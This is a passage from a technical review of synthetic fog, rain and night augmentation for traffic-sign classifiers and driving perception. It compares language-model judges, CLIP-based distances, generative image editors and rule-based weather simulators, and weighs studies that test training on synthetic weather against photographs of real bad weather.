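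Claude and Gemini disagree mostly because Gemini is stricter. Claude accepted 75.9 per cent of the altered pictures and Gemini only 43.8 per cent. With rates that far apart, their kappa could not have exceeded about 0.40, even if Claude had accepted every picture that Gemini accepted. The two judges therefore largely agree on which pictures are better, but differ on how good a picture must be to be accepted. This makes the ranking of the four editors fairly trustworthy, and it was the same with Gemini alone, with the other two judges, and with all three.

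The absolute scores are much less certain. Gemini, the judge that was best at recognising real photographs, accepted 99.4 per cent of them but only 85.0 per cent of Qwen's pictures, the best synthetic ones. Claude and GPT-4o together accepted 99.7 per cent of Qwen's pictures, so the jury's average mostly hides Gemini's 14-point gap. Gemini was also not biased towards its own company. It accepted 65 per cent of the rain pictures from Google's editor, while the full jury accepted 86.7 per cent.

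No people took part in the evaluation by Ruck and colleagues. They cite earlier work in which model and human scores for general image edits had correlations of 0.72 to 0.94, but acknowledge that this may not carry over to weather. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) offers a small direct comparison, in which 77 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked four synthetic rain versions of the same street by realism. People put the paper's own method, CascadeRS, first, the one learned method second and an older rule-based method third. Gemini put the rule-based method first, CascadeRS a close second and the learned method joint last. Gemini's points add up to only about a dozen rankings, so the result suggests that model and human judgments of synthetic rain may differ, but it is not a reliable measure of how much.

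CascadeRS also shows that rule-based rain can look good. Pretrained networks estimate how far away everything is and where the ground lies. Hand-written rules then add reflections, puddles, fog and ten layers of streaks, which are longer and brighter close to the camera. CascadeRS beat the learned method by 2,015 points to 1,718, even though the researchers had already discarded the learned method's faulty pictures. So imgaug and albumentations scored poorly because their generic filters ignore the layout of the scene, and better rules might do much better. However, Tijink and colleagues did not rank the new generative editors. Part of CascadeRS's appeal also comes from the wet road, which is hardly visible in a cropped picture of a sign.

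The jury's scores also do not show whether realistic pictures make better training images, because Ruck and colleagues did not train a classifier. Siedel and colleagues made generated images less realistic but more useful for training by giving them the style of paintings.

### Distance from real photographs

The second measure of realism needs no judge. A network called CLIP turns each picture into a list of 768 numbers, $x$, that describes its content. For each condition $k$, Ruck and colleagues computed the average $\mu_k$ of these lists over real photographs, and the covariance $\Sigma_k$, which records how much the numbers vary and which ones vary together. The relative Mahalanobis distance is then

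$$d_{\mathrm{rel}}(x)=d_k(x)-d_0(x),\qquad d_k(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(x-\mu_k)}.$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where real foggy photographs vary little. The second distance, $d_0$, uses the same calculation for the photographs of all four conditions together. Subtracting it is meant to remove what all road pictures share, such as houses and lane markings, and leave the effect of the weather.

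Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) introduced the subtraction in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* to detect images unlike those a network has trained on. They found that the many features common to familiar and unfamiliar images can obscure the few that separate them. In one test, the subtraction raised the chance of ranking an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one from 75 to 81 per cent.

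Ren and colleagues subtract squared distances, which cancels the part that both distances share, but Ruck and colleagues take the square roots first, so the shared part does not cancel. Suppose the weather contributes 36 to the squared distance from foggy photographs and 16 to the other squared distance, so the relative distance is $6-4=2$. If an unusual street adds 400 to both, the difference between the squares is still 20, but the relative distance shrinks to $\sqrt{436}-\sqrt{416}\approx0.5$. This should matter little for the ranking, because all six programs altered the same 40 streets, but it is a reason to be cautious about claims that one method is four times closer than another.

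Averaged over the four conditions, the distances were 46.5 for GPT-Image-1, 53.7 for Qwen, 57.8 for Gemini and 99.9 for Flux, compared with 201.5 for imgaug and 299.6 for albumentations. Held-out real photographs scored between 0.2 and 3.2. The editors therefore beat the libraries on this measure too, although GPT-Image-1 ranked ahead of the jury's favourite.

The distance looks like the worse guide where the two measures disagree most. Some rule-based "rain" pictures had a blue tint and no visible rain, yet scored −2.4 and 1.6, about as close as real rain. Some of Flux's nearly black night pictures scored between 92 and 142, while night scenes from Gemini and Qwen accepted by all three judges scored between 337 and 406. A team that filtered its training images by this distance could keep black pictures with unreadable signs and discard legible ones.

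### False-looking weather or a changed scene

The judges gave a reason for every rejection, and Ruck and colleagues used language models to sort these reasons. For imgaug, 97.5 per cent of rejections concerned only unrealistic weather. One judge objected that albumentations had laid the same white layer over near and distant objects. By contrast, 66.7 per cent of rejections for Qwen, the best editor, concerned only altered content, as did 74.0 per cent for GPT-Image-1. In one of Qwen's pictures, the fog was convincing, but a black car and a white van had vanished from the road.

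Ruck and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which rules preserve the scene but look artificial, while editors look real but may change the scene. Their counts don't fit this description neatly. Of the rejections of Gemini's pictures, 58.2 per cent concerned only appearance. Shares of rejections also don't show how rarely the judges rejected the best editors' pictures. Complaints about content made up roughly 3.5 per cent of all judgments for Qwen, 4 for Gemini, 11 for GPT-Image-1 and 13 for albumentations. Albumentations, the rule-based library, did worst because it overexposed some snow scenes until most of the detail was gone.

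For training, though, replacing a detail causes a different problem from losing it. Suppose an image editor adds fog to a photograph of a 30 sign and redraws the small digits as an 80. The new picture keeps the label "30", so the classifier learns to read a legible 80 as a 30. Someone skimming the pictures for ugly ones will probably miss the error because the picture looks fine. If the picture were in a test set, the correct answer would be marked wrong. Likewise, if the editor removed a vehicle, a hazard classifier could train on an empty road labelled "vehicle ahead". Darkening a photograph or blending a layer of fog over it can hide a digit, but is very unlikely to turn it into another one.

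The study counted changes anywhere in the scene, so it does not give a rate for signs. Two other papers give reason to expect trouble with them. *HorizonWeaver* (Soroco, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) points out that general-purpose image editors have learned mainly from artistic pictures or pictures of single objects, and struggle with crowded road scenes. *HorizonComposer* (Soroco, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the weather, season or time of day in driving videos. In one of its examples, an edited reference picture contained a yellow traffic light that was not in the original. In another, where the scene was changed to night, two of the four methods compared failed to preserve the words "STOP AHEAD" painted on the road.

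### ChatGPT on small pictures of signs

Fraunhofer IESE's *Data augmentation with Generative AI* (2024) describes a trial on traffic sign photographs from GTSRB. Jöckel and Seifert asked ChatGPT 4o, which could also use the image generator Dall-E 3, to add the conditions that the institute's own rule-based program can add. Most GTSRB photographs are smaller than 100 by 100 pixels, so they contain much less detail for an editor to work with than a full road scene.

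ChatGPT's rain and haze looked acceptable. It also produced a series with light, medium and heavy rain in which the wind changed the slant of the drops. But unlike the institute's program, it applied darkness and backlight to the whole picture without separating the sign from its background. Its motion blur had no direction, and its dirt and steam had no visible effect.

ChatGPT did worse when it had to combine conditions. For a dirty sign at night behind a steamed-up lens, it separated the sign from the background with a triangle that pointed the wrong way, and replaced the background with a grey gradient. Adding explanations to the prompt did not help. Jöckel and Seifert also tried drawing shadows or snow with simple rules and having ChatGPT make them look natural, but they found this disappointing too.

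The trial consists of a handful of examples without scores, but its failures are informative. They concern how light falls on a sign, which the Advai jury had no specific instruction to check. A judge could accept a night street as realistic even if its signs did not reflect the headlights.

### Editors released since then

Both studies tested models that are now old. The ChatGPT trial dates from August 2024, and the Advai study, which appeared in March 2026, tested image editors from 2025. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026), a general benchmark, lists newer editors from all four companies, including GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2, Qwen-Image-3.0 and FLUX.2 Max.

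*SparseWAM* (2026), which describes a model that plans a car's path, contains the closest test of a newer editor on weather. Its developers used FLUX.2-klein-4B to make 1,600 edited road pictures, including 400 of night and 400 of heavy rain. The rest had a vehicle removed or a pedestrian added. Two people checked every picture for realism and unwanted changes, and they rejected 1.82 per cent of the first attempts. Even if all the rejected pictures were night or rain scenes, that would be under 4 per cent of those scenes, whereas the Advai jury rejected 82 per cent of the older Flux editor's night pictures. The images, instructions and judges all differed, so the editor may account for only part of the improvement. The checklist also covered the road layout, other road users and the camera's viewpoint but did not mention signs, so a changed speed limit could have passed.

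Newer image editors still make mistakes when an instruction is precise. *TrafficImag* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on removing or adding a single road user in pictures from roadside cameras. The best, GPT Image 2, succeeded in 90.0 per cent of the removals and 76.7 per cent of the additions. Placing a car in the right lane at the right size is a different task from adding fog, so these rates do not predict how often an editor would change a sign while adding fog.

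A team can measure that rate on its own pictures by comparing edited signs with the originals. At five seconds per sign, checking all of the roughly 39,000 GTSRB training photographs for one weather condition would take about 54 hours. Checking a random sample of 300 would take 25 minutes, and if none of those signs has changed, the rate is probably below about 1 per cent.

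## Whether training on synthetic weather helps in real weather

Synthetic fog may not be useful for training even if it looks convincing and leaves every sign intact. Finding out requires training a model on synthetic weather and testing it on photographs taken in real bad weather. Researchers have done this several times, but mostly with object detectors or segmentation models.

Those results apply only partly to sign classifiers. A detector has to find a small object in a wide street scene before identifying it, whereas a classifier receives an image already cropped to the sign. Segmentation scores depend heavily on roads, sky and buildings, which hardly appear in such a crop. But all three kinds of model use similar networks, and fog or rain weakens the edges and colours they all rely on. If training on synthetic rain helps a detector in real rain, it may well help a classifier too, though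 not necessarily by the same amount.

### Calculating fog from distance

Fog weakens the light coming from an object and adds scattered light of its own, and both effects grow with distance. Most fog programs calculate them with Koschmieder's law. If a pixel has brightness $J$ in the clear photograph and shows something at distance $d$, its brightness in fog is

$$I=J\,t+A\,(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-\beta d}.$$

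Here $A$ is the brightness of the fog, $\beta$ is its density, and $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera.

In fog with $A=220$ and $\beta=0.01$ per metre, a stop sign 50 metres away has $t=e^{-0.5}\approx0.607$. The brightness of a red pixel on the sign rises from 60 to $0.607\cdot60+0.393\cdot220\approx123$, while that of a white letter next to it rises from 200 to 208. The difference between letter and background, which makes the sign readable, shrinks from 140 to 85. At 150 metres it would be 31.

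A single photograph doesn't record distances, so a network usually has to estimate them. Some older programs used distances from laser scanners instead, but the scanners' limited range often left distant parts of the scene free of fog. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, avoid this by using estimated distances, and also remove the blue or green tint that some programs give fog. In 440 comparisons, people preferred the paper's fog to that of an established method 93 per cent of the time.

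The value of $\beta$ has a physical meaning only if the distances are in metres. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues, 2026) uses relative distances between 0 and 1, so its values of $\beta$ run from 0.4 to 3.6. Foggy Cityscapes, a widely used set of street scenes with added fog, uses metres and values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. Visibility in metres is easier to compare. Defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5 per cent, it is about $3/\beta$, or 300 metres for $\beta = 0.01$.

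The calculation is simpler for a sign classifier. All parts of a sign are at nearly the same distance from the camera, so $t$ is nearly the same across the sign, and fog amounts to blending the sign with a uniform grey. A team needs only one distance per sign rather than a full distance map. The Fraunhofer program already estimates that distance from the sign's size in the picture.

### Tests in real fog

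*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) took a segmentation model trained on clear Cityscapes photographs and fine-tuned it on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds synthetic fog to Cityscapes photographs. This improved the model's results on Foggy Driving, a set of real foggy photographs. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (Hahner, Dai et al., 2019) replaced the altered photographs with 25,000 computer-generated street scenes, and its model did better than earlier approaches in real fog around Zurich. Training on both kinds of image worked better still.

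These gains were measured on small test sets. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving has only 101 images. A larger collection from 2018 has 3,808 photographs of real fog, but only 16 of dense fog with detailed labels. A given type of road sign might appear a few times in such a set, or not at all. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* also points out that researchers usually report detection results as an average over many confidence thresholds. A car uses one threshold, so its engineers need to know how many objects the detector misses at that threshold.

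Synthetic fog is less valuable to a team that already has labelled photographs of real fog. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on synthetic fog and then on real fog. With standard settings for the second stage, these detectors did worse than detectors trained only on real fog, which they attribute to biases left over from the synthetic images. Raising the learning rate tenfold, so that the real images changed the network more, reduced the problem. The best result was then 1.17 percentage points better than training only on real fog.

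A team could instead remove the fog from each picture before passing it to the model. In tests by Pouladi and colleagues, training a drone detector with foggy images improved its robustness more consistently than removing the fog did. Removing the fog helped most when the detector had trained only on clear images. However, their tests also used synthetic fog.

### Rain that wets the road

A program that draws only rain streaks leaves the road dry. CascadeRS, the rain program whose realism people rated highly, starts with the road and adds reflections, puddles, fog and streaks in that order. For the reflections, it finds the row $y_0$ where the ground begins and mirrors the scene above it:

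$$R(x,y)=I(x,\,2y_0-y)$$

The program then blurs the mirror image and blends it into the road with an opacity of up to 0.75. Suppose a dark road pixel has brightness 80 and its mirror position shows sky with brightness 220. At the maximum opacity, ignoring the blur and a correction for bright areas, the road pixel's brightness becomes $0.25\cdot80+0.75\cdot220=185$. For puddles, the program uses a smooth random pattern to choose patches of ground, then distorts the reflections there with waves and ripples.

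Tijink and colleagues added these effects one at a time and tested existing segmentation models on the results. Reflections lowered the scores most, and puddles lowered them only slightly further. Simulating only streaks therefore understates how difficult rain is for a segmentation model. For a sign classifier, drops on the lens probably matter more than the wet road. CascadeRS does not simulate these drops, although they are common in ACDC's photographs of real rain.

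### Thirty-five versions of the same streets

In *A-BDD*, Assion, Gressner and colleagues (2024) compared many weather effects on the same photographs. They altered 1,820 clear daytime pictures from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes, in seven ways at five strengths each, producing 35 sets with 63,700 images in total. BDD100K itself has fewer than 100 rainy and fewer than 20 foggy pictures with a label for every pixel.

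Their program simulates overcast weather by weakening the colours and turning the sky grey. It simulates fog by adding haze and blur according to the estimated distance. For glare, it places a sun in the sky and projects each object's outline onto the road as a shadow. Rain comes in four versions: streaks; wet streets, with drops on the lens at the two highest strengths; puddles; and a combination of streaks, wet streets, lens drops and fog. The researchers chose the strengths by eye.

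The researchers first checked whether a weather classifier would mistake the altered images for real bad weather. They trained it on 4,310 real photographs from the internet to distinguish fog, rain, snow and sun, and it classified 78.5 per cent of ACDC photographs correctly. On 12 of the 35 altered sets, it assigned more than 70 per cent of the images to a single class.

At the three highest strengths, the classifier labelled over 91 per cent of the rain compositions as fog. The program's fog effect was convincing, because the classifier labelled 99 per cent of the best set as fog, compared with at most 43 per cent for fog from the Albumentations library. For rain and glare, the library did about as well as the program.

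Assion and colleagues also looked for a measure that would identify useful images without any retraining. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu-\mu'\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma+\Sigma'-2(\Sigma\Sigma')^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average features of the two sets, and $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma'$ describe how the features vary. A second measure, CMMD, uses features from CLIP and does not assume that they follow a normal distribution. The researchers found that an altered set has to be close to real fog and far from the other conditions for the weather classifier to classify it as fog. They therefore divided each set's CMMD distance from each of the other conditions by its distance from real fog and added up the ratios. Across the 35 sets, this score had a correlation of 0.96 with the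 number of images classified as fog.

### Most of the gains in real rain are small

Assion and colleagues then took a segmentation model trained on BDD100K and trained it further on each set separately. They scored it on ACDC's real rain photographs by how well the predicted and true areas overlapped, averaged over 19 classes, with 100 as a perfect score. The model had started at 50.67 in real rain, compared with 61.43 on BDD100K's own test photographs. These are the results after further training:

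| Effect in the training images | Average of five strengths | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain streaks | 51.76 | 51.41 | 52.09 |
| Wet street and lens drops | 51.14 | 50.67 | 51.56 |
| Shadow and glare | 50.98 | 50.68 | 51.31 |
| Overcast | 50.86 | 50.31 | 51.22 |
| Puddles | 50.65 | 50.41 | 50.84 |
| Dense fog | 50.17 | 49.30 | 50.71 |
| Rain composition | 49.86 | 48.37 | 50.76 |

The best set added 1.42 points, about an eighth of the gap between the two starting scores. Eleven of the 35 sets made the model worse. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same photographs to choose the best of 30 training passes and to score the model.

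Part of the gain may be unrelated to rain, since pictures of sun glare helped in real rain nearly as much as pictures of wet streets. Further training on the same 1,820 photographs, unaltered, might also have helped, but Assion and colleagues did not test this. The evidence for rain streaks is better, because they improved the score by at least 0.74 points at all five strengths.

The most complete simulation of rain gave the worst results, probably because it was too strong. The score fell from 50.76 to 48.37 as the simulation's strength increased. Classifiers for Belgian signs also did better after training on mild artificial rain than on heavy artificial rain.

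Sets with a lower FID from real rain tended to give better results (correlation −0.77), and the researchers recommend using such measures to choose training data. But this correlation comes mainly from dense fog and the rain composition, which have high distances and poor results. Among the other 25 sets, the correlation is about +0.4, so sets farther from real rain tended to do slightly better. The best set was slightly farther from real rain than the unaltered BDD100K photographs. FID can therefore help a team reject very unsuitable images, but these results don't support using it to choose among the rest.

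### Better at roads, no better at people

Tijink and colleagues tested CascadeRS on the same real rain photographs. Their training set contained 91 per cent original Cityscapes photographs and 9 per cent with synthetic rain. For comparison, they used the same mix with Cityscapes-Rain, an older set that has streaks and fog but no reflections or puddles. They scored the models in two ways, one counting all classes equally and the other weighting each class by its share of the pixels. These are the scores for one of their two segmentation models, SegFormer-B2:

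| Training images | Real rain, equal | Real rain, weighted | Clear, equal | Clear, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes only | 42.59 | 78.24 | 68.13 | 90.34 |
| With Cityscapes-Rain | 38.82 | 77.53 | 68.86 | 90.15 |
| With CascadeRS | 42.65 | 80.59 | 66.79 | 90.16 |

Training with Cityscapes-Rain made the first model worse in real rain. Training with CascadeRS raised its weighted score in real rain by 2.4 points but hardly changed the score that counts all classes equally, and it lowered that unweighted score by 1.3 points in clear weather. The second model, GCNet, gained more, and its weighted score in real rain rose from 72.41 to 79.58.

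In a further experiment with 30 per cent rainy images, SegFormer's scores in real rain rose by 10.5 points for roads and 13.0 for pavements. Roads cover 14.8 per cent of the pixels and pavements 5.7 per cent, so these two classes added about 2.3 points to the weighted score. That score rose by only 1.8 points in total, which means the other classes got slightly worse on balance.

Signs and people matter more for hazard recognition, but they cover too few pixels to affect the weighted score much. For traffic signs in real rain, GCNet gained about 4 points, while SegFormer lost half a point. In clear weather, both models became worse at recognising signs, with GCNet losing 3.9 points and SegFormer 0.7. GCNet was still almost unable to recognise people in real rain after training on the rainy images. Its score rose from 2.4 to 3.0, compared with about 75 in clear weather.

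The researchers also retrained an object detector on three mixtures that included synthetic rain. None of the mixtures consistently improved detection in real rain without reducing performance in clear weather. The researchers suggest that heavier rain in training might work better, because existing detectors did as badly on CascadeRS images as in real rain only when the simulated rain was very heavy. The A-BDD results are a reason to doubt this. The ACDC photographs also show different streets and come from a different camera, so rain may not be the only reason the detector does badly on them.

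### Rain drawn from the critical range

Volk, Müller and colleagues (2019) at the University of Tübingen used a more systematic procedure in *Towards Robust CNN-based Object Detection through Augmentation with Synthetic Rain Variations*. They first searched for the range of rain conditions in which their detectors performed poorly, then trained on that range.

Their program reconstructs the scene in three dimensions from the two cameras of KITTI, a collection of German driving scenes. It places falling drops between the camera and the background and traces light through more drops on a virtual windscreen. To check the streaks, the researchers photographed a scene in real rain of 52 millimetres per hour and again after the rain stopped. A standard algorithm found on average 16.27 matching corners in the dry scene and 15.71 in real rain. With simulated rain, it found 15.57 at 40 millimetres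 per hour and 13.86 at 70. The simulation therefore seems to disturb a picture more than real rain of the same intensity.

To find the critical range, they tested 360 combinations of nine rain intensities, five angles and eight brightness levels. Both detectors did worse in heavier rain and darker scenes. In the worst case, the average precision of one detector, Faster R-CNN, fell from 50.4 to 2.9 per cent. Average precision combines missed objects and false alarms over all confidence thresholds. The researchers then drew random values from a narrower range, 30 to 80 millimetres of rain per hour and 40 to 100 per cent of the original brightness, and made one rainy copy of each of the 6,800 training images.

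The final test used 2,062 real photographs of heavy rain, mist and wet windscreens from the group's own drives and from dashcam videos on YouTube. The table gives average precision in per cent:

| Added training images | Faster R-CNN, real rain | Faster R-CNN, KITTI | YOLOv3, real rain | YOLOv3, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 50.4 | 5.2 | 48.4 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 7.6 | 48.8 | 3.4 | 37.7 |
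| Gaussian noise | 10.2 | 51.0 | 10.3 | 45.5 |
| Synthetic rain | 11.9 | 50.0 | 12.5 | 47.8 |

Synthetic rain helped both detectors most and lowered their scores on the original test images by less than one point. This is fairly good evidence that simulated rain can help in real rain, because the test photographs came from different cameras and places. But simple Gaussian noise, which requires no knowledge of rain, gave about 60 to 70 per cent of that gain.

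The retrained detectors were still very poor in absolute terms. A stronger detector, RRC, reached 13.0 per cent in real rain without any augmentation, slightly more than either of them. Choosing a better network therefore helped at least as much as adding rain to the training images.

### Real photographs of the dark

*Boosting Object Detection with Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports that a detector trained directly on synthetic low-light images did much worse than one trained on well-lit images. The paper's method instead pairs each dark image with its bright original, so that the network learns properties of the object that do not depend on the light.

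*Similarity Min-Max* (2023) is more directly relevant because it tests classifiers on real night photographs. Its dataset, CODaN, has ten classes, with 10,000 daytime photographs for training and 2,500 night photographs for testing. General methods for coping with unfamiliar images did poorly at night. An approach based on Zero-DCE++, a tool that brightens dark photographs, reached 58 per cent accuracy. The researchers instead darken the daytime images with a network trained to do so, and compare this with simple changes in brightness. A team with night photographs of signs, which GTSRB lacks, could copy this design.

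### When the test weather is synthetic too

Some studies of safety applications report large gains without testing in real bad weather. Vidimlic, Levin and colleagues (2021), in *Image Synthesisation and Data Augmentation for Safe Object Detection*, trained a detector to find runways, aircraft, vehicles and people during a landing. Its average precision was 50.3 per cent on the basic test set and 32.2 per cent on a test set with added snow, rain, fog, clouds, blur and other changes. Adding about 1,000 altered images to the training set raised average precision on the altered test set to 47.7 per cent.

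The same image-processing operations produced the training and test images, so this recovery may not carry over to real snow or fog. Vidimlic and colleagues also pasted aircraft, vehicles and people into 24 background pictures, made 144 images from them, and put half in the training set and half in the test set, so some test images may be close copies of training images. The second detector started from the first one's weights, which gave it more training in total. Even so, it scored only 31.5 per cent for people, compared with 54.9 per cent for the first detector on the basic test set.

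Duong, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision*, provide images for similar work on building sites. They altered 3,109 real scenes in 11 ways, including rain, snow, fog and night, and kept the labels for workers and machines. They did not train a model, and they used real photographs only to judge how realistic their images were. By one measure, 82 per cent of the altered images were closer than the originals to real photographs of bad conditions. Rain at night was the exception, and heavy rain also did poorly on other measures.

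The researchers discarded scenes whose altered versions differed too much from the original, but they did not apply this check to heavy rain, rain at night or snow at night, so a team should inspect those three sets first. The "heavy" fog is also fairly thin, with a visibility of 300 to 500 metres. By the usual definition of visibility, a worker 30 metres away would keep at least 74 per cent of the original contrast.

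Even a test on real photographs may include little bad weather. Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Clear Skies*, rendered 55,187 images of drones over cities in rain, snow, fog and different seasons. Adding them to the training data reduced missed drones and false alarms on real photographs. But those photographs mainly show seasonal changes, such as bare trees and snow on the ground, with little or no falling rain or snow. The rendered images may have helped by making the backgrounds more varied, in which case the result is little evidence of how well the detector works in heavy rain.

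### Planned against random weather

None of these experiments compares planned and random choices of weather settings on photographs of real bad weather, though some make related comparisons. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2018) describes adapting a segmentation model in planned steps from light synthetic fog to dense real fog. In tests on two sets of photographs of dense fog, this worked significantly better than adapting the model directly. But the model also learns from unlabelled photographs of real fog, so the result does not show how to choose settings for synthetic images.

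Mohamed and Huang compared fog of mixed densities with fog of a single density. A mixed-density set with three quarters as many images gave results that were not statistically different from those of the full single-density set. This supports varying the density, but an engineer could do that either systematically or at random.

The Tübingen study comes closest, because its researchers used a search to choose the critical range of rain and brightness. They did not train a detector on values drawn from the full range they searched, so the benefit of the search is unknown and may be small. Drawing rain and brightness evenly from the full range would still put about 21 per cent of the rainy images, or roughly 1,460 of 6,800, within the critical range. Mintun and colleagues found that a classifier needs only occasional examples resembling the test condition, so random draws might have done nearly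 as well. Training one more detector on the full range and testing it on the same 2,062 photographs would have shown how much the search helped for this kind of rain.
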